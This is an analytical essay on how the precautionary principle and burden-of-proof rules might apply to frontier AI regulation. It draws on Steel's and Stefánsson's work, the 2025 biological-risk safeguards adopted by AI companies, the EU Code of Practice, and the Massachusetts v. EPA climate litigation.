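A government could avoid most of this arithmetic by adopting a threshold. It might require a license for any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, and otherwise wait. Officials would then need to know only whether the chance is above 5%. In the example, they would wait at 2% and require a license at 8% and 20%. At 8%, the average loss is 2.4 higher with licensing than with monitoring.

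Two thresholds, at 3.3% and 11.4%, would avoid the error, but anyone who can calculate them has already done the analysis that a threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. The thresholds would also have to change whenever the measures improved or got worse. For example, if monitoring gave a warning only 30% of the time, it would never be the best choice, and a single threshold at about 7.7% would separate waiting from licensing.

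A rule that gives priority to avoiding catastrophe needs some way to disregard tiny risks, because otherwise the smallest increase in catastrophic risk would outweigh any benefit. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves that, under some technical assumptions, two ways of doing this each conflict with a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet.

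One possible addition is a rule that disregards small differences in risk, but such a rule can make preferences circular. Suppose officials ignore any difference of less than one percentage point, and a model with all its safeguards has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Removing one filter raises the chance to 1.8% and makes the model slightly more useful, so they agree to remove it. They agree to remove another for the same reason, which raises the chance to 2.6%. But they prefer the original model to the final version, because a difference of 1.6 points is too large to ignore.

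The other way is a *de minimis* rule, such as one that disregards any risk below 1%. Under that rule, ten models that each had a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe would all pass. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe is about 4%, so officials who looked at all ten together would object to what they had approved one at a time. Stefánsson argues that to avoid this, they would have to evaluate together every policy or product they will ever consider, which is not feasible. This would be a practical problem for a licensing agency, which normally examines one application at a time.

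Defenders of precaution can give up one of the assumptions. An earlier proof by Martin Peterson assumed that a small worsening in the chances of ordinary outcomes can always be balanced exactly by some reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* rejects this because a catastrophe may be different in kind, so that ordinary benefits cannot make up for it. Stefánsson uses a weaker assumption that avoids some objections to Peterson's proof, and reports that Steel reads the results as a list of conditions that supporters of precaution must reject. This position is coherent, but an official who takes it has to explain to the public why ten individually acceptable approvals add up to an unacceptable risk.

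Real thresholds also become outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for models with systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a 2025 statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. The threshold would then cover much of the industry instead of only the frontier.

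### Putting the burden of proof on developers

A burden of proof determines which option prevails when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose experts agree that the probability of danger is between 2% and 20% but cannot narrow the range. If the regulator has to prove danger, it can show only that the probability is at least 2%, so it waits. If the developer has to prove safety, it can show only that the probability is at most 20%, so the regulator requires a licence. Neither rule leads to monitoring, which has the smallest expected loss for nearly half of the range.

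According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this burden usually requires a developer to prove safety to some specified standard. People often assume that the developer would have to prove it with absolute certainty, which would stop all progress. Because the standard must be specified, a burden of proof also needs a threshold, with the problems that thresholds bring.

The best argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that it gives them a reason to investigate. A company that has to demonstrate safety will pay for research, which could narrow the 2–20% range, while a company whose product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise may prefer not to look for dangers. This matters a great deal for frontier AI because developers hold much of the evidence.

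Putting the burden of proof on developers penalizes those whose models are harmless but who cannot show it. With current tests, there may be many such developers, and they have less incentive to investigate if even a thorough investigation would not satisfy the regulator. Alessandra Arcuri's proposal, described in the Encyclopedia, would divide the burden. People who want to regulate an activity would have to provide at least some evidence that it might do serious harm, and its promoters would have to provide certain information before getting approval. For AI, this would spare developers from having to answer every far-fetched fear, but officials would still have to decide what to do if the information left them unsure.

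### Steel's adjustable principle

Steel thinks that no fixed rule fits every case, so he proposes a principle with adjustable parts. Each version has a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution, which he calls the "tripod". One example version recommends replacing an activity with an alternative, if feasible, when there is some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to irreversible harm. Another recommends banning an activity if irreversible harm is merely possible. His Meta-Precautionary Principle rules out versions that would let scientific uncertainty prevent action.

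Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. This requirement is his answer to the paralysis objection. Efficiency requires officials to prefer the less costly of the precautions they can consistently recommend. To choose a version, officials first set a safety target and count any failure to meet it as harm. They then adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that gives a consistent result.

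Suppose the target in the AI example is to avoid any loss above 100, and officials at first require only a scientifically plausible way for the harm to happen. Licensing is the only option that meets the target, because it limits the loss to 50, while monitoring and waiting can both end in a loss of about 200. The principle therefore recommends licensing whether the probability of danger is 20% or 2%, even though at 2% licensing has an expected loss more than three times as large as waiting.

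If losing the possible medicine counts as a harm, licensing might also lead to a loss above 100, and the principle then recommends against its own precaution. Requiring better evidence removes this objection only if the evidence for the danger is stronger than the evidence for the medicine. Otherwise, officials need a different precaution, such as a licence with a quick exemption for medical researchers.

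Whether a lost benefit should count as a harm is disputed. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) sees a "potentially devastating implication" in a proposal to count forgone opportunities as harms. The worry is understandable, because almost every precaution uses resources that could have done some good elsewhere. But if lost benefits never counted, then under the principle a government would do no harm by blocking a life-saving medicine.

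Efficiency can also lead to a worse result on average. A lighter licence might cost 6 and cut the harm to 80. It would meet the target, since the maximum loss would be 86, and it would cost less than the full licence. If "less costly" refers only to the price of the measure, efficiency requires the lighter licence. Its expected loss is lower than the full licence's when the probability of harm is 8% (12.4 against 13.2), but higher when the probability is 20% (22 against 18).

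The target officials choose largely determines which policies this procedure allows. All three original options meet a target of 250, so the regulator can simply wait, but none meets a target of 40. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel leaves terms such as "catastrophic" too vague for this purpose. Steel counts climate change as a possible catastrophe because it could severely harm many millions of people, but he does not count a carbon tax as one, although it might reduce world output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. The reviewer does not dispute these two judgements, but asks how officials should compare an economic disaster with a medical one in less obvious cases. An AI regulator weighing a possible attack against a possible medicine would face that comparison.

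The reviewer also suspects Steel of counting harms two or three times, because he wants caution in the science, in the choice of rule and in the decision itself. In the AI example, suppose the evidence supports a danger of 4%, at which monitoring is the best policy. Monitoring is still best if cautious scientists report 8% instead, or if regulators keep the 4% figure but square the chances to give bad outcomes extra weight. But if the scientists double the figure and the regulators then square the chances, licensing becomes best. Each group is only moderately cautious, but together they choose a policy that neither would have chosen alone. Scientists can prevent this by reporting their best estimate alongside the cautious one.

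### The safeguards of 2025

Some AI companies made a decision of this kind on thin evidence in 2025, when they added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published that October, calls the evidence "limited and contested".

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold to be released with the ordinary protections.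 Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the relevant tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said that it behaved differently from any model they had tried.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It activated the safeguards it reserves for models with high biological capability, and later did the same for gpt-5-thinking. Fortune (2025) reports that the safeguards include refusing suspicious prompts and flagging risky requests for expert review.

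The companies used rules they had written in advance to decide which safeguards to adopt and whether a model needed them, as these models did and Sonnet 3.7 did not. The argumentative norm would not have settled either question. Anthropic's rule combines a threshold with a burden of proof. As Anthropic describes it, a model gets the stronger protections if it reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is far enough below.

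"We could not rule it out" is a very low standard of evidence, and whether it is good enough depends on how burdensome the measure is. Anthropic's filters block a narrow class of requests about biological weapons. They sometimes block legitimate questions, and they require what the company calls a moderate amount of extra computing. In the invented example, a safeguard with a burden of 1 that cut the harm from 200 to 120 would be worth having if the probability of danger was above 1.25%, leaving later warnings aside. Licensing would need a probability above 6.25% on the same basis. A company can therefore sensibly adopt the safeguard on evidence too weak to justify licensing.

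The standard would work badly as a general trigger for licensing. Anthropic notes that establishing a model's status takes longer as models approach the threshold, and anyone using worse tests can rule out less. A government that required a licence whenever it could not exclude a danger might soon require one for every frontier model. It might have good reasons for that policy, but it should defend the policy openly instead of presenting it as the result of case-by-case testing.

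These cases nearly meet Gardiner's conditions. The companies could not estimate the probabilities well, the possible harm was unacceptable, and they gave up relatively little by adding the safeguards. But the safeguards did not guarantee safety, since testers Anthropic paid to look for weaknesses found a few potentially effective ways around them. Each company also wrote its own threshold, judged its own model and kept the right to reverse its decision. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

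### The wording of the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document for frontier developers, includes the precautionary principle. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter.

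In a recital, an introductory statement explaining the purpose of the commitments, the signatories recognise the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks where the "lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". The one consequence they draw is that developers should take account of current trends in the adoption and development of models when identifying such risks.

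That consequence concerns evidence, because it requires a developer to consider where the trend is heading as well as what today's model has been shown to do. This goes further than the argumentative norm, which does not require anyone to extrapolate. But the recital does not tell a developer to withhold a model, add a safeguard or apply for permission, so, like the Rio Declaration, it does not select a policy.

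The commitments that follow do much more. They require a developer to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. The developer must also decide in advance how to use these levels to judge whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for several kinds of uncertainty, including tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and safeguards that people might get round. In the invented example, a margin that raised an estimate of 8% by half would bring it to 12%, just enough to move the choice from monitoring to licensing.

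The developer may then proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards, and assessing the risks again. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision in detail and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

The Code therefore sets a threshold and a margin for error, and puts the burden of proof on the developer. In doubtful cases, another recital often requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The Code is a form of monitoring, like the AI Act, but it adds a strict rule that the company applies to itself.

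The Code lets each developer propose its own levels of acceptable risk, but the developer has to persuade the AI Office that they are appropriate. Two companies with identical test results could set different levels, so one could release its model and the other hold its model back while both follow the Code.

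## Is a norm that selects no policy empty?

The argumentative norm is not empty, although it does less than its supporters might hope. People who call it empty may mean that it forbids no option, which is true. They may also mean that it forbids no reason anybody uses, but officials have used something very close to the reason it bars, and the US Supreme Court once rejected a decision partly because of this. If they mean that it never changes a decision, they are harder to answer, because an official who loses one reason for delay can usually find another.

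### Rules that leave every option open

Sandin and colleagues gave argumentative versions only a paragraph and said these versions were of "rather limited" philosophical interest, because barring arguments from ignorance "does not seem very demanding". Martin Peterson went further and held that a principle without instructions has no normative content. Sandin and colleagues also mention that the European Chemical Industry Council had a prescriptive version of the principle in 1995 and an argumentative one by 1999. A cynic would conclude that the industry had found a version it could endorse without changing what it did.

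Peterson's objection goes too far. Suppose a judge tells a jury to disregard a confession that the police obtained by threats. The jurors may still convict or acquit, so the instruction selects no verdict, but a juror who convicts because of the confession has done something wrong. If there is little other evidence, the jury should acquit. Similarly, the argumentative norm makes it wrong for a regulator to set the probability of danger to zero because the harm is unproved, even where a careful regulator would also have waited.

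Peterson is right that the norm will not tell a minister what to do about frontier models, but that does not make it meaningless.

### Steel's rule about decision rules

Critics often combine the triviality and paralysis objections into what Steel calls the "dilemma objection", which holds that weak versions of the principle are true but trivial and strong versions contradict themselves. He complains that most defenders answer only the charge against strong versions. He thinks even Gardiner's restricted maximin is arguably trivial, because it covers only easy cases.

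Steel's Meta-Precautionary Principle gives the weak idea more content. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it as a requirement to avoid decision rules that are "susceptible to paralysis by scientific uncertainty". Steel mainly objects to relying exclusively on cost-benefit analysis, which he thinks justifies a precaution only if someone can show that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Governments have adopted such procedures. In 1981 President Reagan ordered a cost-benefit analysis of all new federal regulations before their approval.

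The three-regulator example shows how this could stall an agency. Licensing gains 130p − 10 over waiting, where p is the probability of danger. If experts can say only that p is between 2% and 20%, licensing could do anything from losing 7.4 to gaining 16. An agency that may act only after showing a net gain has to wait, even though waiting is its worst option if p is at the upper end of that range.

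A defender of cost-benefit analysis could reply that the agency should use its best estimate. At 11%, licensing beats waiting by 4.3, so the decision doesn't stall. This is a good reply, because the paralysis came from requiring officials to *show* a gain, and a rough calculation doesn't require that. Steel would probably distrust the 11%. According to Boyer's (2019) *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, Steel defines scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model whose predictions are well confirmed for the task at hand. Nobody has such a model for the gravest AI risks, so by this definition officials remain uncertain even when they have a number.

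Steel's principle is still argumentative about AI measures, since an agency that obeys it may license, monitor or wait. But it is prescriptive about procedures, because it forbids a legislature to pass a statute that lets the agency act only on a proven net benefit, however good the legislature's reasons. The argumentative norm would allow that statute if the legislature defended it as a way to stop agencies wasting money. Steel's principle therefore forbids an option, but this gives people who like strict cost-benefit rules more reason to reject it.

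### Does anybody demand full certainty?

The triviality objection is that the norm forbids something nobody does. Sunstein thinks weak versions of the precautionary principle state a truism, and the legal scholar Christopher Stone said that practically no one demands full certainty before acting. If they are right, banning that demand would have almost no effect.

Hardly anyone defends the demand for proof as a principle, but people can still cite a lack of proof whenever it is convenient. The best collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's two-volume study of late responses to early warnings. In its chapter *More or less precaution?*, David Gee describes how companies used scientific uncertainty to defend their products, including tobacco, lead, asbestos, benzene and beryllium. The same thing happened with climate change. Governments took more than 40 years, from the 1940s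 to the 1980s, to apply what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer. Public relations firms working for tobacco companies used "sound science" to mean science that supported the industry.

Some companies also controlled the research that could have proved harm. Senior public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, and the industry had a virtual monopoly on research into it for roughly the next half century. Governments have neglected research into harm too. Over two decades, the European Union had a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and spent about 3% of it on studying their possible hazards. When a government funds so little of this research, it will often be able to say that no harm has been proved.

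This record shows that some people do use missing proof as an excuse, but not that the excuse caused the delays. Gee lists seven barriers to earlier action, including corporate opposition, short-termism and prices that leave out the damage to society. In virtually all the cases, continuing to sell the product looked profitable, so companies would have resisted even without scientific doubt to exploit. Governments also acted quite quickly on a few hazards. For each of three chemicals, four to seven cases of rare cancers or damaged fertility were enough to prompt action, although people had already been harmed by then.

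The choice of cases also matters, since a study called *Late lessons from early warnings* will naturally contain cases of late action. Only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary measures. The agency partly guarded against this bias by also examining 88 alleged false alarms. Steel reviewed the history of environmental policy and concluded, in a passage Boyer quotes, that rushes to unnecessary and seriously harmful regulation are "relatively rare". Boyer objects that this history supports precaution only for health or environmental catastrophes, while Steel applies the principle much more widely. An engineered pandemic is a catastrophe of that kind, but losing control of an AI system has no comparable history of either late action or unnecessary regulation.

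For AI, the triviality objection is partly right. Of the five arguments for delay classified earlier, three did not use the reason the norm bars, and the other two only came close to using it. Because the norm bars only appeals to a lack of "full" certainty, few careful politicians will violate it.

### *Massachusetts v. EPA*

Judges enforced a rule of roughly this kind in a dispute over American climate law. In 1999 environmental organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles. Under the Clean Air Act, the head of the agency "shall" set standards for any pollutant that in his judgment contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

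The EPA refused in 2003, arguing that the Act did not cover greenhouse gases and that, even if it did, regulating them then would be unwise. It said that the President preferred voluntary programmes, that rules for vehicles alone would be piecemeal, and that acting first might weaken America's bargaining position with developing countries. It also wrote at length about scientific uncertainty, quoting a 2001 report in which the National Research Council wrote that a causal link between the gases and the observed warming "cannot be unequivocally established". This is awkward for Stone, because a government agency cited the lack of conclusive proof in an official decision to hold off.

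In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the EPA. It held that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases and that the agency could not decline to regulate them because of "some residual uncertainty", which the Court called irrelevant. If the uncertainty was too profound for the agency to form a reasoned judgment, it "must say so". The question under the Act was whether there was enough information to decide if the gases endangered people.

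This is close to the argumentative norm, but the majority's test excluded more reasons. The majority dismissed the voluntary programmes, the foreign negotiations and the complaint about piecemeal rules as irrelevant to whether the gases contribute to climate change. The norm would have allowed all three, since they are objections to a measure. The Act also required the EPA to regulate once it found a danger, with some latitude over timing and content, so much of the ruling's force came from a prescriptive law.

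Justice Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that the Act does not specify the reasons for which the agency may put off a judgment. He thought an agency ought to consider effects on foreign policy and other programmes. He also thought the EPA had already cited profound uncertainty. After reproducing a long passage from its decision, he wrote, "I simply cannot conceive of what else the Court would like EPA to say." The majority replied that the agency had said only that standards would not be "effective or appropriate" at that time.

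The justices read the same document and disagreed about whether it described a little uncertainty or a great deal. Officials could exploit this by calling every doubt profound. But an agency that does so must claim that it cannot form a judgment at all, which is hard to do if its own scientists have published one.

The majority did not decide whether the EPA had to make a finding, or whether policy concerns could affect what it did after making one. Law & Liberty's *Mass v. EPA Reconsidered* asks whether the agency might have refused to make a finding because it would lead to absurd regulations, and concludes that there is "no way of telling".

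### The finding and its repeal

The ruling did not produce regulation by itself. In July 2008 the EPA was still warning that rules on greenhouse gases could mean an "unprecedented expansion" of its authority. In December 2009, under a new president, it issued the Endangerment Finding, which concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Limits on vehicle emissions followed. The Supreme Court had removed the agency's grounds for refusing, and the election brought in people who wanted to act. It is hard to say how much the ruling or the election would have achieved alone. Opponents challenged the finding in court and lost in 2012 and 2023, according to Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation*.

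In August 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind the endangerment finding. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, one of the agency's arguments was that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding. The agency relied for this argument on a report by five outside scientists engaged by the Department of Energy. A federal court later declared that the department's group had violated legal requirements for open meetings, open records and fair balance.

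The final rule, published in February 2026, dropped both the scientific argument and the report but still repealed the finding. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues that the Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress must decide such a large question. It also argues that the standards are futile, estimating that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower global temperature in 2100 by only about 0.037°C. The agency's head "continues to harbor concerns" about the science behind the finding, but the agency says it does not rely on them.

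The repeal took effect on 20 April. States, advocacy groups and industry groups had asked a federal appeals court to intervene, according to Chemnick's *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (2026). In June the parties were still waiting for a briefing schedule, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The 2007 ruling may not survive if the dispute reaches the Supreme Court. Georgetown Law's *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* points out that all five justices in the majority have left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain.

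### Replacing one reason with another

The repeal illustrates the substitution objection. The EPA gave up the argument from uncertain science and reached the same result on other grounds. If officials can always do this, the norm changes only how they justify their decisions.

The example needs a qualification, because the legal arguments were already in the 2025 proposal. The EPA dropped one reason and kept others, and it did not attribute the change to the 2007 ruling. It wrote that it did not need to settle the science because it lacked legal authority, and it mentioned commenters' concerns about the scientists' report.

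Critics doubt that the agency really gave the argument up. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* accuses it of "cloaking" attacks on climate science as arguments about the statute to avoid supplying evidence. The organisation campaigns for climate regulation, but outsiders can test its charge by asking whether each argument would hold if the danger were certain. The claim that the Act covers only local pollution would hold, and so would the claim of futility, for which the EPA assumed that the climate models were valid. The charge better fits the agency's remark that rising concentrations have done less harm in the United States than the 2009 finding anticipated, which is about the threat, though the repeal does not depend on it.

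A reason can pass this test and still be bad. One can reply to the futility argument that most large sources of emissions look small beside the whole world's, and in 2007 the majority was willing to count a reduction that only slowed the global increase. Publishing the figures also lets outsiders catch mistakes they could not find in a refusal without numbers. The EPA estimated that ending all vehicle emissions would change sea level by 0.09 cm by 2050. It then halved its estimates to represent realistic standards, but printed 0.005 cm instead of 0.045 cm. The error hardly affects the argument.

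A late change of reasons can itself be grounds for a challenge. Harvard EELP reports that 24 state attorneys general and a group of environmental and health organisations asked the EPA in April 2026 to reconsider, objecting that it had relied on technical analyses done after the public comment period had closed.

The norm changes a decision only if the reason it bars was decisive and no other reason survives scrutiny. That may be uncommon, but giving a different reason can also change how long a delay lasts. A minister who says "the harm is not yet proved" can repeat it every year. If the minister instead says that the new agency cannot hire enough staff until 2028, that reason expires, and colleagues can ask about the hiring in the meantime.

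Sometimes the substitute argument is worse for the people the norm was meant to protect. If the EPA had repealed its finding only because the science was uncertain, a later administration could have restored it with better evidence. If the courts accept that the agency has no authority, future administrations will be unable to regulate greenhouse gases under the Act. Similarly, an AI minister who may not cite lack of proof might argue that it isn't the government's role to regulate software, and no test result could rebut that argument. Supporters of the norm can hardly forbid such arguments without turning it into a different norm, so they can only try to defeat them.

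### Who could check the reasons for AI?

The climate litigation depended on rights that the U.S. Supreme Court listed when explaining why it could hear the case. Outsiders could petition the EPA for a rule, the EPA had to explain a refusal publicly, and a court could review the explanation. That review was "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". The justices said they had neither the expertise nor the authority to evaluate the EPA's policy judgments, so they asked only whether its reasons were of a kind that the Act allowed. A court could likewise check whether reasons about frontier AI are of an allowed kind without deciding how dangerous a model is.

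The argumentative norm would need a statute before it could apply to frontier AI. Congress has not given any agency a duty to address frontier models comparable to the EPA's duty to address air pollution, and nobody can petition under a voluntary pledge. A law that only enacted this norm could be short. Researchers, states or members of the public could ask the agency to adopt a safeguard, and the agency would have to adopt it or publish a reason other than lack of proof. The law should say explicitly that this covers decisions about a single model. Otherwise, an agency could present its inaction on one model as a choice not to pursue a particular offender, which American courts do not ordinarily review.

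Speed would be a bigger problem. Ten years passed between the 1999 petition and the 2009 finding, whereas in 2026 the best models went from beating a weakly defended test network to beating a hardened one in under eight months. An AI law would need deadlines measured in weeks, and probably a standing panel of technical experts to give a first ruling before any court. The panel would need confidential access to developers' files, because otherwise an agency could claim profound uncertainty about evidence that only the company had seen.

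No court can send back a vetoed bill or order a parliament to explain why it has not passed one. The nearest equivalent is a legislative committee, such as Liam Byrne's in the House of Commons, which can question ministers and publish their answers. A committee could ask a minister to state the reason for delay, the estimate behind it, and the date by which that reason should no longer apply. It could not overturn the decision, but it could work quickly and start without a new law.

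Companies would use a right of review too. A court that can examine the reasons for refusing a safeguard can normally examine the reasons for imposing one, so a developer with good lawyers could keep a rule in litigation for years. Opponents of the Endangerment Finding were still challenging it more than a decade after the EPA issued it. The finding remained in force throughout, and a legislature could likewise keep an AI safeguard in place while judges hear the case. Developers would then have to comply with a mistaken rule until the court decided, which is easier to justify for a reporting duty than for a ban.
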